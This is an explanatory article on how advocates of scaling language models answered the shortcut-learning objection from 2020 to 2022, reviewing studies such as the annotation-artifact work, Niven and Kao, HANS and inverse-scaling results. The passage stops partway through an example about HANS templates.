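# How scaling proponents answered the shortcut-learning objection, 2020–2022

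## What was the shortcut-learning objection, and who answered it?

The shortcut-learning objection holds that a language model's high score on a test is poor evidence that it has the skill being tested, because the model may have exploited superficial cues in the data. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) found that models often did this on standard tests. For instance, a model could do better than chance on a test of reasoning by favouring answers that contain the word "not". Over the next two years, several people who expected large gains from making models bigger answered the objection, mostly in blog posts, interviews and the framing of their own papers.

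### The models and the tests

In pretraining, the first and much longer stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a large general corpus. BERT, the 2018 Google model at the centre of the critics' work, learned among other things to fill in blanked-out words. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task, which changes its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). In prompting, which became prominent only in 2020, the user gives the pretrained model an instruction (zero-shot) or a few worked examples (few-shot) as text, and the model continues that text with its weights unchanged. Every model in the critics' experiments described below had learned its task from labelled examples.

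Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions with known answers. Many of the disputed benchmarks tested natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts, or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors". Question answering and summarization both partly reduce to NLI, so a system that could really do it would be useful.

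Two large NLI datasets, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018), supplied most of the training and test data. Their creators gave crowd workers a premise (an image caption in SNLI) and asked them to write three sentences: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely not true.

### What the critics found

That procedure left clues to the correct label in the hypotheses. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise there is no inference to make, so the classifier should do no better than always picking the most common label. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%.

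The classifier had found dataset artifacts, accidental regularities that let a model predict the label without doing the intended task. Crowd workers writing thousands of sentences fall into habits. To contradict a premise, they often used "nobody" or "never". To write something neutral, they added a purpose or a cause, and to write something entailed, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The example in SNLI's instructions did two of these things, which may have set the pattern. Length also helped predict the label, because neutral hypotheses tended to be long and entailed ones short. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data that language models wrote.

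To check whether serious NLI systems use these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of the three systems they tried scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They inferred that the systems relied heavily on artifacts, and the gap supports this. But a system using only the classifier's cues would have failed almost all of the hard examples, so these systems were also getting some information from the premise.

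A year later, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reported a starker result for BERT. Each item in the task gives a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants, which are background assumptions that might connect the reason to the claim. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run reached 77%, three points below the average for people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because the items require world knowledge that nobody had supplied, and there were only 1,210 training examples.

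Niven and Kao looked for single words that predicted the right answer, and measured each word's coverage and productivity. Coverage is the share of items in which the word occurs in one warrant but not the other. Productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant containing the word is the right one. With two options, any word with a productivity above 50% can help a model do better than chance. Across the whole dataset, "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%, so a program that picks the warrant with "not" and otherwise guesses at random would get 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. This is well short of BERT's 77%, so BERT must have been using more than this one word. When they trained it on the warrants alone, without the claim and reason, its best run still reached 71%.

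The dataset's design allowed them to run a decisive test. For every item, they added a second version with the claim negated and the right answer switched, leaving the two warrants unchanged. Any rule based only on the warrants picks the same one both times, so it is right exactly once per pair. When BERT was trained on the original data and tested on this balanced set, its best run scored 53% and its average was 50%.

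Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems right for this model and this small training set, although training on negated items did raise accuracy above chance, which they attributed to cues spanning claims and warrants. They also found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did, using subtler combinations of words instead. This is a problem for anyone who hopes stronger learners will outgrow shortcuts, since such learners may just find shortcuts that are harder to detect.

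In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test for a rule they suspected models of following, which is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The rule is invalid, but it usually gives the right label in MultiNLI's training data, where 2,158 examples support it and 261 contradict it. An ordinary test set from the same source won't expose the rule, because it usually gives the right label there too.

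Their test, HANS, is a challenge set, meaning a test set built so that a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. The rest of HANS consists of items on which the shortcut happens to be right, for comparison. McCoy and colleagues wrote thirty sentence templates and generated 1,000 examples from each, choosing nouns and verbs so that no sentence would look implausible whoever did what to whom. Here is one pair:

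- Premise: The senators were helped by the managers.
- Hypothesis: The senators helped the managers.

Every word of the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers" occurs in the premise "The senators were helped by the managers", so the overlap rule gives "entailment". But the managers are the helpers in the premise, which doesn't establish whether the senators ever helped them. The correct label is therefore "non-entailment", which in HANS covers both "neutral" and "contradiction". The rule also gives "entailment" when the premise is "The authors were supported by the tourists" and the hypothesis is "The tourists supported the authors". This time the label is correct, but only by luck. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, got 100% of the passives like the second example right and 0% of those like the first.

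The same lopsidedness runs through the whole set, which also covers two narrower versions of the rule. Chance is 50% throughout.

| Rule: the premise entails... | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made up of its words | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken stretch of its words | 99% | 4% |
| any complete phrase or clause inside it | 98% | 16% |

The same model scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. Difficulty alone does not explain the drop. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, scoring 76%, but they did about equally well on both kinds of item, and linguists scored 97%.

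McCoy and colleagues blamed the training data more than the model, because other work had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. The results were less consistent when they left some sentence types out of the added data. When they left out entailed passives, BERT's accuracy on those sentences fell from 100% to 0%, probably because the remaining passives were all non-entailments and the model had learned a new shortcut of treating every passive as a non-entailment.

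### The objection as an argument

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped results like these and many from image recognition under one definition. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on a benchmark's data but fails when the cue it relies on is removed or reversed. Their running example is an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass they stand on and fails when a cow is on a beach. Developers usually split one pool of data at random into training and test sets, so the grass appears in both and the test can't distinguish the intended rule from the shortcut. That requires out-of-distribution data, which is drawn from a different source or pattern than the training data.

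With this in hand the objection runs as follows:

1. A high benchmark score is good evidence of a skill only if a model without the skill would be unlikely to get it.
2. On several prominent language benchmarks, models can get high scores through shortcuts, and when researchers removed or reversed the cues, the models' accuracy fell sharply, sometimes to chance or below.
3. So high scores on such benchmarks do not show that a model has the intended skill.
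4. So rising scores from one generation of models to the next do not show progress towards that skill. They may only show that models are getting better at finding cues.

The experiments directly support the second step for particular models and datasets. Extending the conclusion to other benchmarks, or to models that didn't yet exist, requires extrapolation. The conclusion is also only about what the scores can prove, so someone can accept all four steps and still believe that language models are acquiring real skills. Geirhos and colleagues say explicitly that neural networks may well acquire high-level abilities, but they advise crediting a model with one only after ruling out a shortcut as the explanation.

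They were pessimistic about scale, though. They held that datasets keep offering shortcuts even when they grow by orders of magnitude, and that pretraining of the sort used for BERT and GPT-2 had not solved the problem. They cite only Niven and Kao for the claim about pretraining, and that study tested BERT but not GPT-2. So in 2020 the evidence on how much pretraining could do was thinner than their wording suggests, which left room for a reply.

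### Who answered

The people who answered the objection held stronger or weaker forms of the scaling hypothesis, the claim that making simple networks much larger and training them with much more data and computing power is enough to produce ever more general abilities. On this view, the networks don't need a new architecture or built-in grammar.

Scaling proponents responded to the objection when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any comparable predecessor, and its developers used it through prompting alone. In the paper describing it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) cited all three of the critics' language studies above and presented the findings as a problem with fine-tuning on narrow data. Their co-author Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, was already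 known for his confidence in large networks. He had said that once data and computing power were available, all that was missing was the conviction that the approach would work.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, quotes that remark in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay that he has since revised. The essay was the fullest public defence of the hypothesis at the time, and it argued that predicting text well enough eventually requires understanding it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and later Astral Codex Ten, presented the case to many readers outside the field.

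Samuel Bowman, an NLP researcher at New York University, comes up in the same dispute but doesn't belong with this group. He led the building of SNLI, helped build MultiNLI, and then co-wrote the paper by Gururangan and colleagues that exposed the artifacts in both. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he accepted the critics' experiments but objected to colleagues who cited old models' failures as if they applied to new ones. He expected larger models to be more capable but saw no reason to think scale would fix their social biases.

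Scaling advocates were a minority among NLP researchers, and a smaller one than those researchers supposed. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), including Bowman, surveyed the field for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They asked whether scaling up existing techniques, with the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% agreed, while respondents had guessed, on average, that 47% would. This was the widest gap between guess and reality in the survey. About 72% thought the field put too much emphasis on scale, and 88% thought it put too much on benchmark scores, which suggests that many researchers sympathized with the critics' doubts about scores.

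These figures should be read with care because they come from 327 active researchers, about 5% of the survey's target population, with Americans overrepresented and more than a third recruited through Twitter. The question was also about a very strong claim, that scale will solve practically everything. A researcher could reject that claim and still believe that larger models rely less on shortcuts. For example, 57% of the same respondents considered recent large-scale models a significant step towards artificial general intelligence.

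Scaling advocates made three replies to the objection. First, they argued that shortcuts came from small models and narrow fine-tuning data, and would fade as models grew and data broadened. Second, they argued that training on broad text forces a model towards general solutions, because much of that text can't be predicted from superficial cues. Third, they argued that prompting avoids a dataset's artifacts, because the model isn't trained on that dataset's labelled examples.

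## Do larger models rely less on shortcuts?

The simplest reply to the shortcut-learning objection is that models use shortcuts because they are small. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen recalls a pre-GPT-3 worry that language models might be "too small to do more than absorb the simple surface-level signals" in their training text. He answers that the approach had only needed more data and computing power than anyone had been willing to risk, and cites GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 as evidence.

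This reply could mean that larger models make fewer mistakes overall, which hardly anyone disputes, or that they depend less on superficial cues, so that removing or reversing a cue lowers their performance less. Only the second claim addresses the objection, because the critics already accepted that scores were rising and questioned what the scores were evidence of.

### What an average score leaves out

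Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. In 900 of them a superficial cue points to the right answer, and in the other 100 it points to the wrong one. Here are three imaginary models:

| Model | Cue helps (900 questions) | Cue misleads (100 questions) | Whole test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 85% | 40% | 80.5% | 45 points |
| Large A | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 55 points |
| Large B | 88% | 80% | 87.2% | 8 points |

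Large A beats the small model by nine points but does no better on the questions where the cue misleads. Large B barely depends on the cue, but anyone choosing by the overall score would pick Large A. These numbers are invented, but *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) includes a proof that relying on a spurious feature can reduce a model's error on test data from the same source as its training data.

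A model can also improve on the misleading questions while the gap widens, if it improves faster on the rest. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a case involving Codex, an OpenAI language model fine-tuned on computer code. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code than smaller ones, but the gap between their performance on buggy and clean prompts was also larger. Whether this counts as progress depends on whether the goal is working code or a model that is less affected by bugs in the prompt.

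Scott Alexander's retests of failed prompts and Samuel Bowman's figures on newer models can't show whether larger models rely less on shortcuts unless they separate questions where the shortcut works from questions where it fails. Testing this requires models that differ mainly in size and questions on which the shortcut fails.

### Language models of different sizes

The first large comparison, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020), used a looser kind of test, training models on one dataset and testing them on another for the same task. For instance, a model might learn to classify short reviews by film critics as positive or negative, then have to classify long reviews by ordinary viewers. The paper compared BERT and similar pretrained models with older systems that had either no pretraining or only pretrained word representations.

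Pretraining helped a lot. When the source of the data changed in a test of sentence similarity, the older systems' correlation with the correct ratings fell by between 0.20 and 0.55, while the correlation stayed the same for RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on about ten times as much text. But size alone did not reduce the losses. On the film reviews, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 87.5% for BERT Base (110 million weights) and from 93.6% to 88.3% for BERT Large (340 million). The larger model was more accurate on both kinds of review, but its accuracy dropped slightly more. In another similarity test, where the models were trained on news headlines and tested on other news sentences, BERT Large did worse than BERT Base on the new sentences. Its correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.64, compared with 0.87 to 0.70 for BERT Base.

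This was a surprise because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, larger models do reduce such losses in image recognition. Even the benefit of pretraining may depend on clean data. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) found in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* that pretrained models were less robust than older ones after exposure to noisy data.

These results count against the idea that robustness simply grows with size. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts, because a change of dataset alters the topic, style and vocabulary along with any cues. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) reports that one question-answering model, based on a BERT-like network called ELECTRA, scored 89% on questions from its own dataset and between 36% and 62% on five others. For questions where one of five known shortcuts didn't apply, the paper estimated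 minimum losses of between 0.2% and 11%. Most of the drop on new datasets must have come from something other than those five shortcuts.

HANS is a more direct test, because the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer on half of its items. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned four models on MultiNLI and averaged five runs. BERT Base scored 62.5% on HANS, BERT Large 71.4%, RoBERTa Base 74.1% and RoBERTa Large 77.1%. A BERT network with no pretraining scored 49.9%, which is chance. Both size and extra pretraining text therefore seemed to help on HANS.

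Tu and colleagues then asked where the improvement came from. In 727 of MultiNLI's roughly 393,000 training examples, the overlap rule gives "entailment" when the right label is something else. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, probably because the two teams matched words differently.) Tu and colleagues removed more and more of the non-entailment examples, starting with those whose sentences overlapped most, and accuracy on HANS fell steadily. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, like the network with no pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause a similar drop.

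This qualifies the claim about size. The pretrained models were better at learning from a few exceptions to the overlap rule, but they followed the rule when there were no exceptions, so they had no general resistance to it. RoBERTa Large held up slightly better than the others as the exceptions disappeared, so size and pretraining may have given it a little extra resistance.

In a second challenge set, PAWS, the exceptions are harder to learn from. The task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and many of the pairs in PAWS use the same words in a different order, such as "Which flights go from Paris to Rome?" and "Which flights go from Rome to Paris?" The usual training data for this task contains only 247 such exceptions. BERT Base scored 36.1%, BERT Large 40.1%, RoBERTa Base 42.6% and RoBERTa Large 39.5%, all below the 50% expected from random guessing. A BERT network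 trained only on the task's own data, with no pretraining, scored 40.6%. When Tu and colleagues trained the models directly on examples from each challenge set, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. They attribute this to PAWS's longer and more complex sentences, which average 21 words compared with 9 in HANS.

### A threshold on HANS

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, covered a wider range of sizes, including four versions of BERT smaller than the usual one. All of the models in this table learned the task from MultiNLI:

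| Model | Weights | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 67.4% | 50% |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 76.3% | 52.3% |
| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 78.4% | 51.1% |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 80% | 52% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84% | 69% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90% | 82.1% |

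The four smallest models show the problem with average scores. From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, accuracy on MultiNLI rose by almost thirteen points, while accuracy on HANS stayed near chance, the 50% a model would get by always answering "entailment". HANS scores rose steeply in models larger than BERT-medium.

This part of the evidence supports the second claim. RoBERTa-large averaged 82% on HANS, so even if it got every item right where the overlap rule works, it must have got at least 64% right where the rule fails. McCoy and colleagues' BERT got between 4% and 16% of those items right, depending on the version of the rule. So the larger models weren't just following the same rule with fewer errors.

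The number of weights can't fully explain the differences in HANS scores. ALBERT, a variant of BERT that reuses the same weights in several layers, scored 69.2% with only 11 million weights, far more than BERT-small got with 29 million. The training procedure mattered too. With a standard training program, BERT-base scored 54% on HANS instead of 69%, although its MultiNLI score was almost the same. Bhargava and colleagues found that models needed longer fine-tuning to do well on HANS, though the extra training often did little for their MultiNLI scores. Tu and colleagues had found the same thing, and explained that models take longer to learn the exceptions to a shortcut than the ordinary examples. A developer who stops training when the MultiNLI score levels off will therefore stop too early.

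Doing fairly well on HANS also doesn't mean a model has stopped relying on word overlap. Bhargava and colleagues took MultiNLI examples that the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa found hard, and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words. BERT's accuracy rose by 18 points on entailments and fell by 29 on contradictions, while RoBERTa's rose by 12 and fell by 8. If the damage had only confused the models, accuracy should have fallen about equally for every label. The researchers suggest that when a model can't detect anything subtler, the remaining word overlap pushes it towards "entailment".

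### How a larger network can do worse

In image recognition, a larger network can rely more on a shortcut than a smaller one does. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks to decide whether the person in a photograph had blond hair. In the training photographs, blond hair was correlated with being female, and blond men were rare. The researchers divided the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender, and recorded the worst-group error, which is the error rate in the group where the network did worst. A network that judges hair colour by gender will have a high worst-group error even if its average error is low.

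Under ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every network size. The researchers therefore used a common remedy, weighting each training example by one divided by its group's share of the data, so that the four groups counted equally even though one had very few photographs. With this remedy, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and more than 60% for the largest, although average error fell as the networks grew.

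Sagawa and colleagues attribute the large network's errors on blond men to memorization. A small network can't memorize every blond man, and since these men now count heavily in training, it has to find features that work for everybody. A large network can use gender for most of the photographs and memorize the few exceptions. It then makes no errors in training but misclassifies blond men it hasn't seen before. They argue that large networks tend towards solutions that require less memorization, so these networks use a shortcut such as gender when exceptions are rare and the shortcut is easier to read than the real feature.

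They tested this in a simulation with 3,000 data points, where they controlled how often the cue agreed with the label and how noisy it was compared with the real feature. When the cue agreed with the label 90% of the time and was much less noisy than the real feature, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the largest models levelled off at about 55%. When the cue agreed with the label only half the time, the large models did better than all of the small ones.

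Sagawa and colleagues' results concern images and appear only when the trainer gives extra weight to the rare groups, so they don't contradict the HANS results. Their networks also hadn't learned to predict text. The right rule may be relatively easy for a pretrained language model to learn, because the model already represents a good deal of grammar. Still, the experiments show that extra capacity has no fixed effect on shortcuts, because a network can use it either to learn what the exceptions have in common or to memorize them.

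### Tasks on which larger models did worse

By 2022 the largest language models were hundreds of times the size of BERT, and people used them by prompting. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, offered money for tasks on which larger models did worse. It drew 99 submissions and awarded eleven third prizes but no higher ones, mainly because no entry showed convincingly that the failures would matter in practice. The organizers tested entries on several families of models, including some that contestants couldn't see, so that a task would not win by exploiting one family's quirks.

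One winner, Hindsight Neglect, involves a shortcut in the strict sense. The prompt describes ten bets and says whether taking each one was the right decision. These answers are correctly based on the odds, but all the good bets also happen to win and all the bad ones happen to lose. The final question describes a bet whose outcome goes against the odds. For example, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so the right answer is that he shouldn't have taken it. A model that has learned to judge bets by their outcomes will answer that he should have.

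Small models performed at chance. Somewhat larger ones fell below chance, which means they were systematically following the accidental pattern. The reply about small models predicts the opposite, that larger models depend less on shortcuts. A model has to be fairly capable to detect a spurious pattern in ten examples, so an improvement in ability can first appear as reliance on a new shortcut.

In one of the other tasks, the model must finish a famous quotation with an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. In another, larger models tended to answer questions as if the word "not" weren't there. These failures resemble shortcuts, though the cause may be a strong memory for common phrases or a failure to take in the instructions. Another task, on a pattern of logical inference, is hard to interpret because the right answer was always "Yes", so a general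 lean towards "No" would be enough to take a model's accuracy from 100% to 0%.

Before the organizers had published their full analysis, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the eleven tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models, in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion weights and was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. As the models grew, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, including Hindsight Neglect. It rose throughout on one task and kept falling on the other four.

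Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. In their account, small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models ignore it. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits Hindsight Neglect well. McKenzie and colleagues report that accuracy on that task fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4.

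This improvement is not a general fix. Performance can start to rise again with scale without returning to its original level, and Wei and colleagues say that the largest PaLM often did no better than the smallest. On the quotation task, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On a task where the model had to ignore instructions hidden in the text it was copying, several model families improved and then got worse as they grew. A trend among smaller models is therefore poor evidence of whether the next larger model will do better or worse.

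Wei and colleagues also found that one worked example in the prompt removed the steady decline with size that PaLM had shown on four tasks. They reason that the example discourages the model from doing the distractor task instead of the intended one, because the two give different answers. Tu and colleagues found something similar in fine-tuning, where the larger models did well on HANS only if the training data contained cases that broke the shortcut rule.

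### Does scale only make existing abilities more reliable?

Some people who took scaling seriously expected less from it than Branwen did. The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, thought most of the advance in language models had already happened in the smallest of the new ones, such as BERT Base and the smallest GPT-2. In his view, making them larger mostly "de-noises" abilities they already have. A larger model writes for longer before producing nonsense, but its failures are just as bad.

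He argued that because the training objective penalizes a model most heavily where its predictions are worst, extra capacity goes first to its weakest areas. A model should then become passable at a huge range of things before it is good at any of them, and improve gradually everywhere instead of suddenly acquiring new skills. He had also spent a long time reading the output of a Tumblr bot he ran on models from 774 million to 6.1 billion weights. He could barely notice the difference after each step up in size, but he could after several.

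This is a version of the first claim, that errors become rarer, with a doubt about whether anything deeper changes. The HANS results only partly fit it. BERT-base sometimes avoided the overlap rule, though its scores varied a lot between runs, and the larger models avoided it more consistently. That looks like an existing ability becoming more reliable. But the four models smaller than BERT-base showed almost no sign of the ability, even as their ordinary accuracy rose, which looks more like a threshold.

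In a comment on the post, janus, another pseudonymous writer, objected that greater reliability can amount to a new ability. If a task takes 100 steps and the model gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. At 99% per step the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. This is a good reply to the idea that de-noising is unimpressive, but it has no bearing on shortcuts, because a model could become 99.9% reliable by following a cue that is nearly always right.

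nostalgebraist doesn't cite the critics' shortcut studies, and he didn't test for shortcuts. His one experiment asked how well GPT models of different sizes could predict the next name in a list of American presidents. He complained that enthusiasts judged models by prompting, which mixes up whether a model can do a task with whether it has guessed what the task is. That complaint applies to his own impressions too. He published the post as an unfinished draft that he no longer fully endorsed, and added a note that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, included sudden improvements at around 100 billion weights.

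### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly support a modest form of the second claim, that dependence on cues tends to fall with model size but does not disappear. The clearest measurement is in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), which asked models which of two things has the larger value of some quantity, and measured how much more often they were right when a cue happened to favour the right answer. The strongest cue was the order of the two names. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, was almost twice as likely to be right when the item with the larger value came in the position the model preferred.

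Larger models gave more weight to knowledge of the two items, while small and mid-sized models were mostly more sensitive to the items' order. But two weaker cues persisted at every size. Models were about 10% to 25% more likely to be right when the more famous item was also the larger, and about 5% to 15% more likely when a cue based on word co-occurrence favoured the right answer. The original dispute lacked this sort of evidence, which measures knowledge and cues separately in the same models.

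*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that answer questions from documents fetched for them. It tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights by changing features of the documents that shouldn't affect the answer. The largest models were still sensitive to these features, though robustness generally rose with size, except for one type of change that even small models handled well. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, was less robust than DeepSeek-V3, the model it came from. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) later presented several tasks on which more reasoning makes accuracy worse.

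The benefit of size also depends on the type of error. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted faults into a chain of reasoning and checked whether models still reached the right answer. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a 0.19 gain in robustness to arithmetic errors, but only 0.03 to skipped steps and to misleading suggestions that invite a model to agree with the user. Smaller models were already fairly robust to both, so there was less to gain. Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on some ordinary questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 such problems in standard benchmarks, making up between 4% and 11% of each benchmark. However, those problems were selected because larger models failed them, and the failures need not come from shortcuts.

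The results favour larger models least when the cue is in the data used for further training. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights after training on data in which either 10% or 90% of examples contained a spurious cue. In one instruction-following task, with a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the 70-billion-weight model scored highest in both conditions. It also lost the most as the cue became more common, falling from 42.4% to 38.2%, while the 3-billion-weight model fell from 37.4% to 35.8%. With ordinary fine-tuning on the 90% data, the largest model came last, at 31.4% compared with 33.8% for the smallest. These differences are too small to show that size makes the problem worse, but they give no sign that a 70-billion-weight model is safe from a spurious cue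 that helps it during training.

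## Was narrow fine-tuning data to blame?

When OpenAI released GPT-3, the usual way to apply a large language model was to fine-tune it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task. Brown and colleagues open the GPT-3 paper with three reasons to look for an alternative. Labelled data is costly to collect for each new task, and people can pick up most language tasks from an instruction or a couple of examples. They also write that the potential to take shortcuts by exploiting spurious correlations "grows with the expressiveness of the model and the narrowness of the training distribution".

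A more expressive model can represent more complicated rules, and in practice it usually has more weights. A training distribution is narrow if its examples are all similar, so an accidental pattern can run through most of them. On this account, fine-tuning combines the risks of an expressive model and narrow data, because developers make a model large so it can absorb a lot in pretraining, then train it on a small, uniform dataset.

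In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues support this with five studies. They cite Hendrycks and colleagues for the observation that larger models don't necessarily do better on out-of-distribution data. They cite McCoy and colleagues, and a 2019 paper by Yogatama and colleagues, as evidence that fine-tuned models can be too specific to their training data. They cite Gururangan and colleagues, and Niven and Kao, for the claim that benchmark scores may exaggerate a model's ability at the underlying task. Brown and colleagues use the critics' results as an argument for prompting rather than disputing them.

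"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" did not test whether narrow fine-tuning data was to blame. Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work, so they could not compare a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a prompted one, and they reported no result on HANS, which had been public for more than a year. Their closest test was ANLI, an NLI dataset for which crowd workers wrote items that fooled the strong models of the time. On its third and last round, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 33%, which is chance with three labels, and the full model closed almost half the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned system. On RTE, an older NLI test, GPT-3 scored 69.0% with 32 examples in the prompt, compared with 71.7% for a fine-tuned BERT Large.

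These scores are not evidence that GPT-3 avoided shortcuts. Neither test separates items where a known shortcut works from items where it fails, and a model that scores close to chance isn't doing the task, with or without shortcuts.

### An awkward prediction about size

If the risk of shortcut learning grows with both a model's expressiveness and the narrowness of its training data, then among models fine-tuned on the same narrow dataset, the largest should be the most prone to shortcuts. Anyone who says that shortcuts are a weakness of small models predicts the reverse. A scaling advocate can hold both views only if the claim about size is limited to models trained on broad data and then prompted.

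The results on fine-tuned models don't fit the GPT-3 paper's prediction well. All the models that Bhargava and colleagues tested had learned NLI from MultiNLI, and the large ones did far better on HANS than the small ones. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger networks relied more on a shortcut, but this was in image recognition, and only when the trainer gave extra weight to rare groups. The study that Brown and colleagues cite on this point found that larger models are not always more robust, which is a weaker claim than saying they are less robust. Brown and colleagues refer only to the "potential" to exploit correlations, which a large model could have without using it. But then their argument no longer predicts how large fine-tuned models will behave.

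The other half of the argument, about narrow data, has much better support.

### What MultiNLI left out

McCoy and colleagues searched MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples for cases that bear on the three versions of the word-overlap rule:

| Rule: the premise entails... | Examples that support it | Examples that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made up of its words | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken stretch of its words | 1,274 | 72 |
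| any complete phrase or clause inside it | 1,004 | 58 |

Each row includes the rows below it. The numbers in the first row add up to about 0.6% of the training data, so more than 99% of the examples give a model no direct evidence about whether the rule is valid. Most of the remaining examples support the rule.

Even the 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the overlap rule than their number suggests. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise is negative, and still use the overlap rule for everything else.

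MultiNLI's sentences come from several genres, so McCoy and colleagues suspected that the cause was the method of asking crowd workers to write hypotheses, which seldom produces a false hypothesis using only the premise's words. Data can be broad in topic and still lack the examples that would rule out a shortcut. This matters for the scaling reply because broad pretraining text helps only if it contains such examples and the model connects them to the task.

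If missing exceptions caused the problem, adding them should fix it. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples, about 8% of MultiNLI's size, from the same thirty templates as HANS. BERT then scored nearly 100% on HANS, while its accuracy on MultiNLI's own test set barely changed (84.4% with the added examples, 84.1% without). An ordinary test could therefore hardly distinguish a model that followed the overlap rule from one that didn't. Better data was not enough for every model, since one older system that ignores word order still got only 26% right on items where the broadest version of the rule fails.

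A model could also reach 100% by memorizing the thirty templates. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with some templates left out of the added data, then tested the models on the omitted templates. Some results were impressive. BERT had never recognized that "The senators mentioned the artist" doesn't entail "The artist mentioned the senators". After training on other kinds of exception, it got every item of this type right.

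Other results suggest that BERT had merely become readier to answer "non-entailment". Consider these two premises:

- Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor.
- Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors.

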